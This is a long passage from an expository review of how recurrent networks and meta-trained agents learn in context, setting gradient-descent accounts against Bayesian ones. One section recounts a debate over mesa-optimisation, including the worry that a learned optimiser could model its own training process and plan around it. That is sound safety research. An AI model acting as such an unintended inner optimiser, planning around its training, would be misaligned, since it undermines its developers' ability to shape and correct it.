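Locality is also less of an obstacle for the simple predictors in most of these experiments, because the delta rule needs only the input to a synapse and the error of the receiving neuron. Irie and Gershman suggest how a synapse might carry out this rule. In their proposal, the fast weights are the strengths of AMPA receptors, which pass rapid signals between neurons. The value to store corresponds to the calcium level in the receiving neuron, which depends mainly on NMDA receptors. AMPA receptor strength can change within seconds, while NMDA receptors usually change more slowly.

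Multiplying calcium by the incoming activity gives the additive rule of linear attention. The delta rule also requires the neuron to subtract its current response from the calcium signal. Irie and Gershman suggest that this subtraction could come from a calcium threshold set by recent activity, an old idea in neuroscience. The synapse strengthens when calcium is above the threshold and weakens when it is below.

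Irie and Gershman also point out that some plasticity doesn't depend on the receiving neuron's firing. In one form found in the hippocampus, a signal from a third group of neurons determines what the synapse stores. This resembles a layer with separate keys and values and would avoid the extra factor xⱼ that can reverse an update. They call their account of fast weights in the brain speculative, and no experiment has tested the whole scheme.

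Even the harder cases may not require virtual weights. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020) derived e-prop, a biologically plausible plasticity rule that uses gradient descent and approaches the performance of backpropagation through time, in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*. Evidence of gradient-like learning in an animal would therefore not show whether the result was stored in synapses or in activity.

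### Recordings that could separate the proposals

Capone and Falorsi propose a test based on when information appears in neural activity. Their simulated robot has to walk down a corridor and then turn left or right towards a target that stays on the same side over several trials. At the start of a trial, when the robot only needs to walk straight ahead, the activity already revealed the correct side in the system with virtual weights, but not in a system that learned through synaptic changes.

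An experimenter could run the same test on an animal with electrodes in the relevant brain area. A negative result would count against the model with virtual weights if the electrodes reached the right neurons. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because an animal could store the side in its synapses and also keep it in mind while it waits.

The model of Subramoney and colleagues predicts instead that new information appears first in firing thresholds or other slow properties of neurons and only later in synapses. Recordings of firing might not reveal this information while the neurons are quiet. To detect it, an experimenter could apply the same electrical current to a neuron before and after learning and compare how readily it fires.

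Interventions would give stronger evidence than recordings. If activity holds the virtual weights, briefly silencing the relevant neurons between trials should erase what the animal has just learned. Information in firing thresholds should survive a brief silence but fade within seconds, while synaptic changes should last longer. Drugs that block rapid synaptic change should prevent learning through fast weights but not learning through activity. This test is difficult because the drugs would have to leave ordinary signalling intact, and the receptors involved in plasticity also help to sustain activity.

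To test whether the learning rule follows a gradient, experimenters would also have to vary the input and the error independently. Under the delta rule, the connection does not change when the animal's prediction is already correct, even if both neurons are highly active, whereas a plain Hebbian rule would keep strengthening it.

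## Reinforcement learning agents that adapt with frozen weights

Capone and Falorsi's bandit learners ran a learning rule that the researchers had copied into them. In 2016, two teams showed that a recurrent network can also learn to solve bandit problems without a copied rule, by training on many such problems with only the rewards as feedback. Their results led to a theory of the brain's prefrontal cortex, and later to a dispute about whether trained networks contain their own optimisers.

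### Past rewards as inputs

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and receives rewards but is never told the right action, and training adjusts its weights so that it earns more reward. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) adapted the method of Hochreiter and colleagues to this setting. At every step, the new agent, an LSTM, received its own previous action and the reward that followed, instead of the previous correct answer that Hochreiter's network had received. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) described a very similar system with a GRU.

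Both teams meta-trained their agents on a family of related tasks. The outer loop was an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusted the weights to raise the total reward for a whole run in one task. The agent can therefore increase this total by using its early actions to find out which task it faces. In the version by Duan and colleagues, a run can include several attempts at the same maze, and the network's state carries over from one attempt to the next.

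At test time, both teams gave the agent new tasks and kept its weights fixed, so any improvement within a task was inner learning.

### Bandit results

Wang and colleagues began with two-armed bandits. Each arm pays 1 with its own unknown probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent has 100 pulls. They trained an LSTM with 48 units on 20,000 such problems and tested it on 300 new ones. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for such problems. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings. When they removed the reward from the inputs, the agent did no better than chance.

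Duan and colleagues tested larger problems. The table gives the average total reward for three of their nine settings:

| Arms and pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

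The GRU could slightly outscore the Gittins index because the index is optimal for an endless series of pulls in which later rewards count less, and because the researchers had to approximate it. On the largest problem, the GRU scored well below the index. To find out why, the researchers trained the same network to imitate the index's choices, and it matched the index's score. The network could therefore represent a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had found.

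The GRU also started ahead and then fell behind in random decision problems with ten states and five actions. After 10 episodes it had earned a reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. After 100 episodes it had earned 1,913.7, compared with 1,973.9.

### Procedures that fit the training tasks

The agents did especially well when the tasks shared some structure. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on bandits whose two payoff probabilities added to 1, so each pull also gave information about the other arm. These agents did about as well as the Gittins index on such bandits, but worse on bandits with independent arms. Agents trained on easy versions, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, also coped with hard ones, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

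Another bandit had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout identified the best arm, so 0.3 meant arm 3. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then the best arm for the remaining four pulls. This strategy earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the ordinary arms one by one until finding the best.

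The policy gradient rule that Capone and Falorsi used, with one score per arm, could not do this. After a payout of 0.3, it would raise the score of the eleventh arm and lower all the others, including arm 3. The agent must have learned during training what the payout meant. This rules out that simple gradient rule, but the agent could still be taking a gradient step on some other set of virtual weights.

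A more direct comparison with gradient descent used bandits whose payoffs changed during the run, slowly in some runs and quickly in others. The researchers compared the agent with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic model of animal learning:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the expected reward, r the actual reward and α the learning rate. This is the delta rule with a constant input of 1, so each update is an online gradient step on the squared error. With α = 0.5, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a reward of 1.

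The agent lost less reward than the Rescorla–Wagner rule did with its best fixed learning rate. When Wang and colleagues fitted the rule to the agent's choices, the fitted learning rates were higher in runs with fast changes. But the fit improved when they allowed for choices that the estimated values did not explain, and they concluded that the agent's algorithm was not exactly Rescorla–Wagner.

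Even a good fit would not have shown that the agent used the fitted rule. In a later experiment, the team fitted the same rule to an agent that performed explicit Bayesian inference, and the fitted learning rate also rose when payoffs became volatile. Any procedure that weights recent rewards more heavily in volatile periods will appear to have a higher learning rate in those periods.

### The two-step task

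Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever actions came before a reward, from model-based reinforcement learning, which uses knowledge of where actions lead.

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, action A leads to state X with a probability of 75% and to state Y otherwise, while action B has the opposite probabilities. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better state can differ from run to run. Suppose the agent chooses B, lands in X and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat B. A model-based learner infers that X is probably the better state and switches to A, which leads to X more often.

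The trained agent behaved like the model-based learner, although the outer algorithm that trained it was model-free. The network may plan ahead, but it could also produce this pattern with a few fixed responses, choosing A after a reward in X or a failure in Y, and B otherwise. The researchers acknowledged that other interpretations were possible.

### The prefrontal cortex as a trained learner

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain learns in the same two loops. In the standard theory, dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the difference between received and expected reward, and this signal changes the strength of synapses. Two findings fit this theory poorly. Activity in the prefrontal cortex tracks recent choices, rewards and values, as if it ran its own learning algorithm. Dopamine signals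 also reflect knowledge of a task's structure that simple model-free learning wouldn't provide.

Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine slowly trains the synapses of a recurrent network made up of the prefrontal cortex and connected regions. They suggest that training over many related tasks produces a second learning procedure, which runs in the network's activity and handles fast learning within each task. They argue that three conditions are enough to produce this second procedure: a recurrent network that receives information about past actions and rewards, a model-free algorithm that adjusts its synapses, and a series of related tasks.

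They tested the idea by training LSTMs on six tasks from earlier experiments and then fixing the weights:

| Experiment | Animals or people | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys choose between two targets with changing payoffs | Prefrontal neurons encode the last action, the last reward and the current value | Units encode the same quantities |
| People choose between options with stable or volatile payoffs | They learn faster in volatile periods | It also learns faster, and 37% of units track volatility |
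| The rewarded target switches, and monkeys experience the change at one target | The dopamine response to the other target changes too | Its prediction errors change in the same way |
| Rats perform the two-step task | Their choices look model-based | Its choices look model-based |
| Monkeys repeatedly choose between two new objects, one of which hides food | After long practice, they choose correctly from the second trial | It does the same with new images |
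| Researchers block or trigger dopamine in rats | The rats' preferences shift | Its preferences shift when the researchers alter its prediction-error input |

In the two-step task, a model-based algorithm's prediction errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's prediction errors, while a model-free algorithm's accounted for almost none. In the volatility task, the outer learning rate was 0.00005, while the rates fitted to the network's behavior were orders of magnitude larger. The last experiment suggests that dopamine, besides changing synapses, might carry information about recent rewards to the prefrontal network, which could alter an animal's choices without any synaptic change.

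These matches are qualitative, as Wang and colleagues intended, and show that the theory could explain many findings at once. NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn* points out that the researchers did not demonstrate that the prefrontal cortex necessarily learns this way. Wang and colleagues suggested two tests. Disrupting dopamine signals during early training should prevent model-based behavior from developing, and inactivating the prefrontal cortex should stop dopamine signals from reflecting task structure.

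The simulations also don't show which algorithm the network runs. Wang and colleagues call it a full reinforcement learning algorithm because it explores, estimates values and improves its choices, but a gradient rule with an adjustable learning rate would do all of this, and so would Bayesian inference. The units that track value and volatility are consistent with either procedure, since both require those quantities. The team did not compare changes in the network's state with gradient steps.

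### A dispute about emergence

In 2020, Adam Scholl wrote about the theory and an interview with Matthew Botvinick, who led the work. Botvinick had described how training with one learning algorithm seemed to produce another spontaneously. Scholl found this alarming because nobody had set out to create the second algorithm, and it had appeared under conditions so general that future AI systems would probably meet them. He considered it a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had introduced that term for cases in which a trained model is itself an optimiser.

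Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, replied that the result followed from basic theory. An agent that faces a new bandit doesn't know which arm is best, so any good policy has to use the rewards it has seen so far. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so we should expect it to find one that explores first and then exploits what it has found. Shah objected to people treating a predictable result as strong new evidence, though he didn't object to calling this a learning algorithm that runs in the network's activity.

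Evan Hubinger agreed that the experiments revealed little about the networks' internal structure. He also argued that the inner learning arises because the outer algorithm can learn from an action only after the agent has taken it, so if acting well within a run requires learning, the network itself has to do that learning.

Scholl answered that experienced machine learning researchers had presented the finding as novel. He also thought the two-step results sounded like search, and that an agent could hardly find its way out of new mazes so reliably without doing something one could reasonably call search. Shah replied that the paper by Duan and colleagues presented a method that worked, not a surprising discovery, and that the 2018 paper was for neuroscientists, who might well have found the result new. He added that if "search" covers all such behavior, then any generally intelligent agent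 trained this way performs search by definition, and the experiments still provide no evidence about how likely that is.

Shah's argument is convincing about what a good policy must do, but it gives less insight into whether training will find one. On the task with pairs of new objects, only 14 of 50 networks reached top performance, and the GRU fell short on bandits with 50 arms. The experiments were therefore informative about the second of the three claims, that training finds inner learning, even if it was predictable that successful agents would use their history.

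### The hidden state as a belief

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, gave the critics' view a formal version. They treat the whole family of tasks as a single environment that the agent can observe only in part. Its full state is a pair (o, i), where o is what the agent observes and i is the identity of the current task, which it never sees. To act well in such an environment, an agent needs a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state given everything that has happened. For a bandit, the belief changes after an action a and a reward r by Bayes' rule:

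b′(i) ∝ P(r | a, i) · b(i)

After the agent receives a reward, the new probability of task i is proportional to its old probability times the chance of that reward in task i. Alver and Precup proposed that the hidden state acts as this belief about the task. In their account, an agent that seems to be learning a new task is working out which task it is in. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) likewise groups the two problems together, since both require the agent to combine information over time.

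To test whether the normal agent's state served as a belief about the task, Alver and Precup trained a second agent whose state they reset after each episode. From the second episode onwards, they told this agent which task it faced. If the normal agent's state did serve as such a belief, the two agents should behave alike.

Both agents adapted with their weights frozen. In a bandit where one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave none, both guessed on the first pull and then always chose the rewarded arm, averaging 9.5 out of 10. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both searched during the first episode and went straight to the goal in the second, with an average of 15.5 steps.

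The experiment shows what information the state carries, but not how the network computes it. With only two possible tasks and no randomness in the rewards, one pull reveals which task the agent faces. The Rescorla–Wagner rule would also score 9.5 on this bandit. If both estimates start at 0.5 and the first pull gives no reward, that arm's estimate falls to 0.25 and the agent switches for good. If the pull gives a reward, the estimate rises and the agent stays. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a gradient learner from a Bayesian one. The state also doesn't have to hold the belief in a simple form. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) reports that near-optimal agents often lack compact belief states.

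Alver and Precup also use their account to explain failures. Other researchers had trained an agent to make a simulated ant run forwards and found that it could not make the ant run backwards. On Alver and Precup's account, the agent had no suitable belief about running backwards because that was not one of its training tasks. An agent with an inner learning rule as general as backpropagation should at least have begun to adapt, which suggests that this agent had learned something narrower.

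### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Whether any of these agents is a mesa-optimiser depends on what counts as an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues use a strict definition, under which an optimiser must search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because people did all the optimising when they designed it.

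Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* argues that this definition leaves out an important class of systems. Selection means looking through many possibilities and picking one. Control means steering towards a goal through actions that the system can't take back, as a thermostat or a guided missile does. In response to the 2020 dispute, Demski applied the distinction to trained networks, where selection is called mesa-search and control is called mesa-control.

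Nevan Wichers objected that the task with pairs of images might be solved by the very simple heuristic of usually picking the image that has given the most reward recently and occasionally picking at random. If there are two images with fixed rewards, an agent can choose perfectly from the second trial onwards by repeating its choice if it was rewarded and switching if it wasn't. Another participant replied that researchers in the field usually think training has built an approximation of Bayesian inference into these networks' weights, not just such heuristics. That would be a more capable procedure, but it still needn't involve search.

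Demski considered explicit search the more worrying case, because a system that searches could model the world, including its own training process, and plan accordingly. But inner learning without search could matter too, since a learner can adapt to new situations in ways that a thermostat can't. Demski also questioned whether the agents had learned a general learning procedure. If long rainy spells tend to continue, a good weather model will predict rain more confidently after each rainy day. Its improvement will look like learning from examples, although the model has only captured a regularity in its training data. Demski did not know whether the reinforcement learning agents had learned a general procedure or only captured regularities of this kind.

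Adaptive behavior can't establish mesa-search, because a controller, a table of responses or a good statistical model can also produce that behavior. Evidence of an inner gradient step would be more relevant because it concerns the computation itself. Such a step improves a candidate (the predictor) against an objective (the prediction error). Repeating the step on stored data, as the multi-step version of GRIL does, is a simple form of search.

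However, some gradient steps fit the definition poorly. A network that takes a single batch step from zero never computes an error or improves on an earlier candidate, so its objective may exist only in our description of it. Online steps that follow real actions, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, are closer to control because each correction responds to an outcome that the agent can't undo.

Demski was mainly concerned with systems that search for plans. Even if a network took repeated inner steps on a regression problem, it would be searching for a better predictor. Showing that an agent searches for plans would require evidence that it uses its state to evaluate several possible courses of action before choosing one.

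## Bayesian updating as the rival explanation

Alver and Precup's idea that the hidden state holds a belief about the current task is one case of a more general claim. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued that a network that fully minimises its meta-training loss must make Bayesian predictions. It behaves as if it took the mix of training tasks as its prior and updated that prior after every example. If they are right, inner learning is statistical inference, and gradient descent is at most one way of carrying it out.

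### Why meta-training rewards Bayesian predictions

Suppose every training task is a coin with an unknown chance of heads, and all chances between 0 and 1 are equally common. The network reads the flips so far and gives a probability of heads for the next one. Of all the training sequences that start with heads, two thirds continue with heads, because coins that favour heads are more common among them. After the first flip, these sequences look identical to the network, so it has to give the same probability for all of them, and ⅔ gives the lowest average loss.

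Bayes' rule gives ⅔ as well. For any history of examples, the best output likewise averages the predictions for all possible tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given that history. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive distribution. Binz and colleagues cite a 1975 theorem by Aitchison as proof that no other prediction does better on average. The prior comes from the choice of training tasks, not from the loss function.

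In their insect example, Binz and colleagues assume that the average lengths of species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. After three insects of one species measuring 16, 12 and 15 cm, Bayes' rule predicts 13.8 cm for the next, slightly below the plain average of 14.3 cm. A recurrent network they meta-trained on simulated species made predictions very close to those of Bayes' rule.

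The argument requires that the network can represent the Bayesian predictor and that training finds it. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees training will find it.

### Two counts for a coin

A Bayesian predictor doesn't have to remember the whole sequence of flips. After t flips with h heads, its probability of heads is

(h + 1)/(t + 2)

so two counts are enough. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads both give ⅗. Such a summary, which keeps everything in the history that matters for prediction, is a sufficient statistic. A recurrent state needs to hold nothing more.

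The same rule can be written as an error correction. With p as the current probability and x as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the next flip changes p by

p ← p + (x − p)/(t + 3)

where t is the number of flips before it. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a learning rate that falls from ⅓ to ¼ to ⅕. With a fixed rate of 0.5, the rule would give 0.69 after heads-tails-heads and 0.81 after tails-heads-heads, because recent flips would count more.

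### Recursive least squares on the two pairs

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) work in a similar way. Assume that w has a normal prior distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each y equals wx plus normal noise with variance 1. Let m be the mean and P the variance of the belief about w before a new pair. Bayes' rule multiplies the density of that belief by the probability of the pair. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the product is

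−(w − m)²/(2P) − (y − wx)²/2

This is largest where its slope is zero, which gives the new mean m′ and variance P′:

m′ = m + P′x(y − mx)

1/P′ = 1/P + x²

The change in the mean is the error y − mx, times the input x, times a gain P′. An online gradient step on the squared error has exactly this form, with the learning rate in place of P′. Here the rate is the uncertainty about w that remains after the pair:

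| Pair | Error | Input | Rate P′ | w after the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | 1 | 2 | 1/6 | 4/3 |

For the query x = 3, the prediction is 4. The Bayesian update used here is the recursive least squares update that *Preconditioned DeltaNet* approximates, with the prior in place of the penalty on large weights.

*Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) describes recursive least squares as a special case of the Kalman filter. The Kalman filter computes the exact Bayesian update for linear systems with normal noise, including systems whose hidden quantities change over time.

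With several inputs, P is a matrix, so storage grows quickly. For 20 inputs, the state must hold 20 means and 210 distinct entries of P, or an equivalent set of 230 numbers. Plain online gradient descent needs only the 20 weights.

### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

For regression with normal weights and noise, then, a single update can be both Bayesian and a gradient step. Even a batch step can give the Bayesian answer, since a rate of 1/6 moves w from 0 to 8/6 = 4/3. But the correct rate, 1/(1 + Σx²), depends on the inputs, and would have been 1/3 if both inputs had been 1. A layer with a fixed rate can therefore match the Bayesian answer only on average.

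The accounts also agree when a gradient step is the best a network can do, as Mahankali and colleagues proved for a single linear attention layer.

Bayesian updating and gradient descent differ most clearly when the prior rules out some values of w. Suppose w was always 1 or 2 in training, and the network then receives the pair (1, 10). The Bayesian estimate is almost exactly 2 and can never go higher. A gradient step from zero at a rate of 0.5 gives 5.

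Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared the order in which two kinds of network learn. He meta-trained LSTMs on linear functions with up to five inputs and outputs, and used gradient descent to train ordinary two-layer networks on one such function. Each function can be split into independent components of different strengths. The ordinary networks learned the strong components first, and took about nine times as long to learn a component 50 times weaker. The LSTMs took 1.05 times as long. Exact Bayesian regression also learns all the components together.

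This result is weaker evidence against an inner gradient step than it seems. The ordinary networks are delayed because they have two layers, whose weights multiply each other. With a single-layer predictor y = Wx and inputs like Rabinowitz's, plain gradient descent also learns strong and weak components at the same relative speed. The experiment is therefore evidence against backpropagation through a deep inner network, but not against the simple steps that linear attention performs.

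A second experiment used curves made of five sine waves. When the training curves contained only the three highest frequencies, the LSTM didn't fit the lower ones at all. A Bayesian predictor would ignore them too, since its prior gives them no probability, whereas an ordinary network trained by gradient descent learns low frequencies first. The prior clearly shaped what the LSTM could learn, but the LSTM could still have fitted the three highest frequencies by gradient descent.

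### Comparing states as well as predictions

Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020) also compared their internal workings. They used 14 tasks with known Bayesian solutions, each 20 steps long. Ten required an LSTM to predict the next draw from a distribution with unknown parameters, such as a coin, a three-sided die or a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The other four were two-armed bandits. The team trained ten LSTMs on each task, with 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits.

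On the prediction tasks, the measure was how far the LSTM's probabilities diverged from the Bayesian ones after the same observations. On the bandits, where several strategies can be equally good, the measure was reward. After training, the LSTMs were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents. Training runs that differed at first all ended up with nearly the same behavior.

To compare internal states, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed map turns each state of the second into a state of the first, and the matched states produce the same output and stay matched when both machines receive the same input. The researchers trained small networks to act as the maps, one in each direction, and tested them on new episodes. They measured how far each mapped state was from the real one, and how much the output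 changed when the mapped state replaced it.

Mapping the LSTM's states onto the Bayesian ones worked well by both measures. Mapping in the other direction often produced outputs that didn't match. The researchers suspect that the LSTMs store more information than they need. For example, an LSTM may have different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. A map can merge these states into one pair of counts, but it can't recover both states from that pair.

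A network can avoid this problem if it is designed so that the order of the examples doesn't affect its output. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, built such a network, which repeatedly pools information from all the observations and refines its state by adding corrections. They proved that, under certain regularity and training conditions, its parameter estimates approach the best possible statistical accuracy as the data grow. The network arrives at sound inference through a procedure that looks much like iterative optimisation.

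Mikulik and colleagues also found that a good state map can be misleading. On the bandits, the states of untrained LSTMs often mapped onto the Bayesian states about as well as those of trained LSTMs did. A large random network gives nearly every history its own state, so a flexible map can compute the counts even if the network doesn't. The test must therefore also check that the outputs match.

The study examines the trained network's state as well as its behavior. It shows that the state contains the sufficient statistics and changes in step with them, but it doesn't identify the arithmetic behind those changes. For a coin, the two counts can be converted into the current probability and the next learning rate, and back again, so an LSTM that counts and one that corrects its errors at a falling rate would both pass the study's tests. The tasks also didn't include regression from x to y.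 The closest task was estimating the unknown mean of a normal distribution, where the Bayesian update also corrects errors at a falling rate.

### Counts in a Mamba layer

Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, got closer to the arithmetic. They trained a single-layer Mamba on sequences of two symbols, with new random transition probabilities for each sequence. The Bayesian probability that symbol j comes next is

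(nⱼ + β)/(n + 2β)

where n is the number of times the current symbol has occurred before, nⱼ is how often j followed it, and β depends on the prior. The trained layer's predictions matched this formula closely.

In a simplified version, the researchers could also see how the layer did it. Its decay factor had settled near 1, so old transitions kept their full weight, and its readout cancelled the counts for every symbol except the current one. In another experiment, a special token marked a change in the transition probabilities. Mamba set the decay factor to 0 at that token, which reset the counts.

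These counts are closely related to a gradient step. If symbols are encoded as one-hot vectors, with the previous symbol as the key and the next one as the value, then the sum Σvkᵀ of linear attention is a table of transition counts. Multiplying the counts for a given previous symbol by a learning rate gives the prediction after one batch gradient step from zero. Adding β to each of those counts and dividing by the new total gives the Bayesian prediction. Finding this sum in a network's state therefore can't decide between the two accounts, because they differ in how the network turns the sum into a prediction.

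### A proof for selective state-space models

Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, make the strongest case for inference over optimisation. Their tasks have a hidden state z that changes at every step, and the network receives only noisy observations x of it:

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + noise

xₜ = C zₜ + noise

The matrices and noise levels differ from task to task, and the network has to predict the next observation. If they were known, the Kalman filter would give the best estimate of z:

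ẑₜ = A ẑₜ₋₁ + Kₜ(xₜ − CA ẑₜ₋₁)

Here K is the gain, which again depends on the remaining uncertainty. The estimate is a gated recurrence, because it multiplies the old state by one matrix and the new observation by another. Zhang and Xing give the first matrix as A − KC, although their filter equation implies A − KCA. The error doesn't matter here, because a layer that can represent one of these matrices can represent the other.

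Their first theorem concerns a simplified Mamba-type layer. As the number of training tasks and the sequence length grow, the layer's predictions approach the Bayesian ones and reach the best possible statistical accuracy. The theorem assumes that the training tasks cover all possible systems, the observations reveal enough about the hidden state, the gates are sufficiently expressive, and training reaches a global optimum.

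Given the last two assumptions, much of the conclusion follows from the general argument about meta-training. The assumption about the gates is also strong, because the gates in Zhang and Xing's layer depend only on the current observation, while the right gain for an unknown system depends on everything observed so far. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training an actual Mamba model would produce a Kalman filter.

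The second theorem compares this layer with gradient descent when the observation noise is strongly correlated over time. The layer's excess error is smaller, by a factor that grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. But the rival is a predictor that minimises

Σ(y − xᵢ)² + λy²

and the solution is just the average of the past observations, shrunk towards zero. Take the sequence 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729. Its average is 0.86, but the next value is 0.656. Gradient descent on successive pairs, with each value as the input and the next as the target, would find the factor 0.9 and predict the next value correctly. The theorem shows that ignoring time is costly. It doesn't separate Bayesian inference from gradient descent in general.

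In the experiments, a one-layer model with 16 hidden units was trained on 100,000 random systems and came close to the Bayesian error on new systems, while a linear transformer levelled off at a higher error. A small Mamba also did better than a transformer at predicting artificial text with changing hidden topics. Both comparisons measured only predictions, so they don't show whether the trained layers computed anything like a Kalman gain.

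### Good behavior with poor beliefs

Rewards are a less direct training signal than prediction errors, and training on them produces less Bayesian states. Kuo and colleagues applied the simulation test to recurrent agents on six kinds of task, including bandits whose payoffs change. They compared standard agents, trained only on rewards, with agents whose recurrent part learned to predict the next observation and reward. In the predictive agents, a separate network chose actions from a compact summary of the recurrent part's state.

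On the easier tasks, both kinds of agent earned close to the best possible reward. The predictive agents' summaries generally matched the Bayesian beliefs much better than the standard agents' did. The standard agents had a compact layer of the same size, so the layer alone didn't account for the difference.

On harder tasks, the difference also affected behavior. In a version of the eleven-armed bandit, the standard agent learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't use the answer consistently, whereas the predictive agent learned the optimal strategy. In another task, the agent must choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure, and can listen for unreliable clues at a penalty to its score. After training with clues that were right 70% of the time, the agents were tested with clues that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agent scored −15.9 on average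 and the standard agent −25.6.

These results weaken the inference from Bayesian behavior to Bayesian representation. An agent can act almost optimally while its state encodes the relevant information in a form quite unlike a belief, and that form may stop working when the task changes.

### The reply from the gradient side

A supporter of the gradient account can accept the whole argument about meta-training and still object that it describes an ideal. Real networks have limited size and training, and some can't represent the Bayesian predictor at all. The gated network of Zucchet and colleagues, for example, did no better than one gradient step on noise-free examples from which a Bayesian predictor would have recovered the function exactly. Of the two accounts, only the gradient account correctly predicts this result.

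A recurrent network's state size also limits how closely it can match the Bayesian prediction. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that if the next symbol depends on the last k symbols, a close match requires a state that grows at least in proportion to 2ᵏ. For transformers, *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that the gap to the Bayesian prediction depends on both the number and the length of the training sequences.

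How closely a network matches exact Bayesian updating also depends on the task. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, measured how far networks' uncertainty was from the exact Bayesian value. An LSTM's error was 0.009 bits when it only had to rule out answers it had already seen, but 0.411 bits when it had to track a changing hidden state. Mamba's error on the second task was 0.024 bits. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the LSTM's larger error to its "fixed gating", but an LSTM's gates do change with its input and state, so the cause may be training.

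The objection is strongest for inputs unlike those in training. Meta-training penalizes errors only on histories that occur in the training tasks, and Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees sensible behavior in states the network never reached. Two networks that agree on every training task can still behave differently on other inputs if they have learned different procedures.

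In his linear experiment, Rabinowitz tested the LSTMs on functions with components stronger than nearly all of those in training, and the LSTMs increasingly underestimated them. Exact Bayesian regression with the training prior would have fitted these functions, because its estimate doubles when all the targets double. A gradient step from zero has the same property, so the LSTMs weren't following that rule either. When Rabinowitz trained new LSTMs on larger functions, the strength at which they began to fail rose roughly in proportion.

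## Experiments that separate gradient descent from other algorithms

To identify what a network computes, an experiment has to use conditions under which the candidate procedures give different predictions. Rabinowitz tested his LSTMs on unusually large functions, and the results counted against both exact Bayesian regression and a gradient step from zero. On more ordinary functions, the LSTMs' predictions might have been close to those of both procedures.

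### What each kind of test can exclude

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), with the query x = 3, show how such conditions work. In the table below, the gradient steps use a rate of 0.1, and the Bayesian estimate assumes that the prior and the noise each have variance 1. The last procedure returns the target of the stored example nearest to the query.

| Procedure | Prediction | First target raised by 1 | Pairs in reverse order | All inputs doubled |
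|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch step | 2.40 | 2.70 | 2.40 | 9.60 |
| Online steps | 2.16 | 2.34 | 2.22 | 5.76 |
| Least squares | 4.80 | 5.40 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Bayesian estimate | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.57 |
| Nearest example | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Matching predictions are the weakest evidence that a network uses gradient descent. They rule out algorithms that give different answers on the tested data, but the choice of a free setting, such as the learning rate, can make different algorithms agree. For example, a batch gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 predicts 4.8, the same as least squares.

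Sensitivities measure how much the prediction changes when one input or target changes, which rules out procedures that reach the same answer by weighting the examples differently. Raising the first target by 1 adds 0.3 to the batch prediction but only 0.18 to the online one, because the second online step reduces the first example's contribution. Sensitivities also depend on the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.2 the batch step again looks like least squares.

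Shifted data can distinguish the two algorithms even when their predictions match on the original data. With the inputs doubled, the batch gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 predicts 19.2, while least squares still predicts 4.8. A network's failure on shifted data is harder to interpret, because the network may carry out a gradient step accurately only within the range of its training data.

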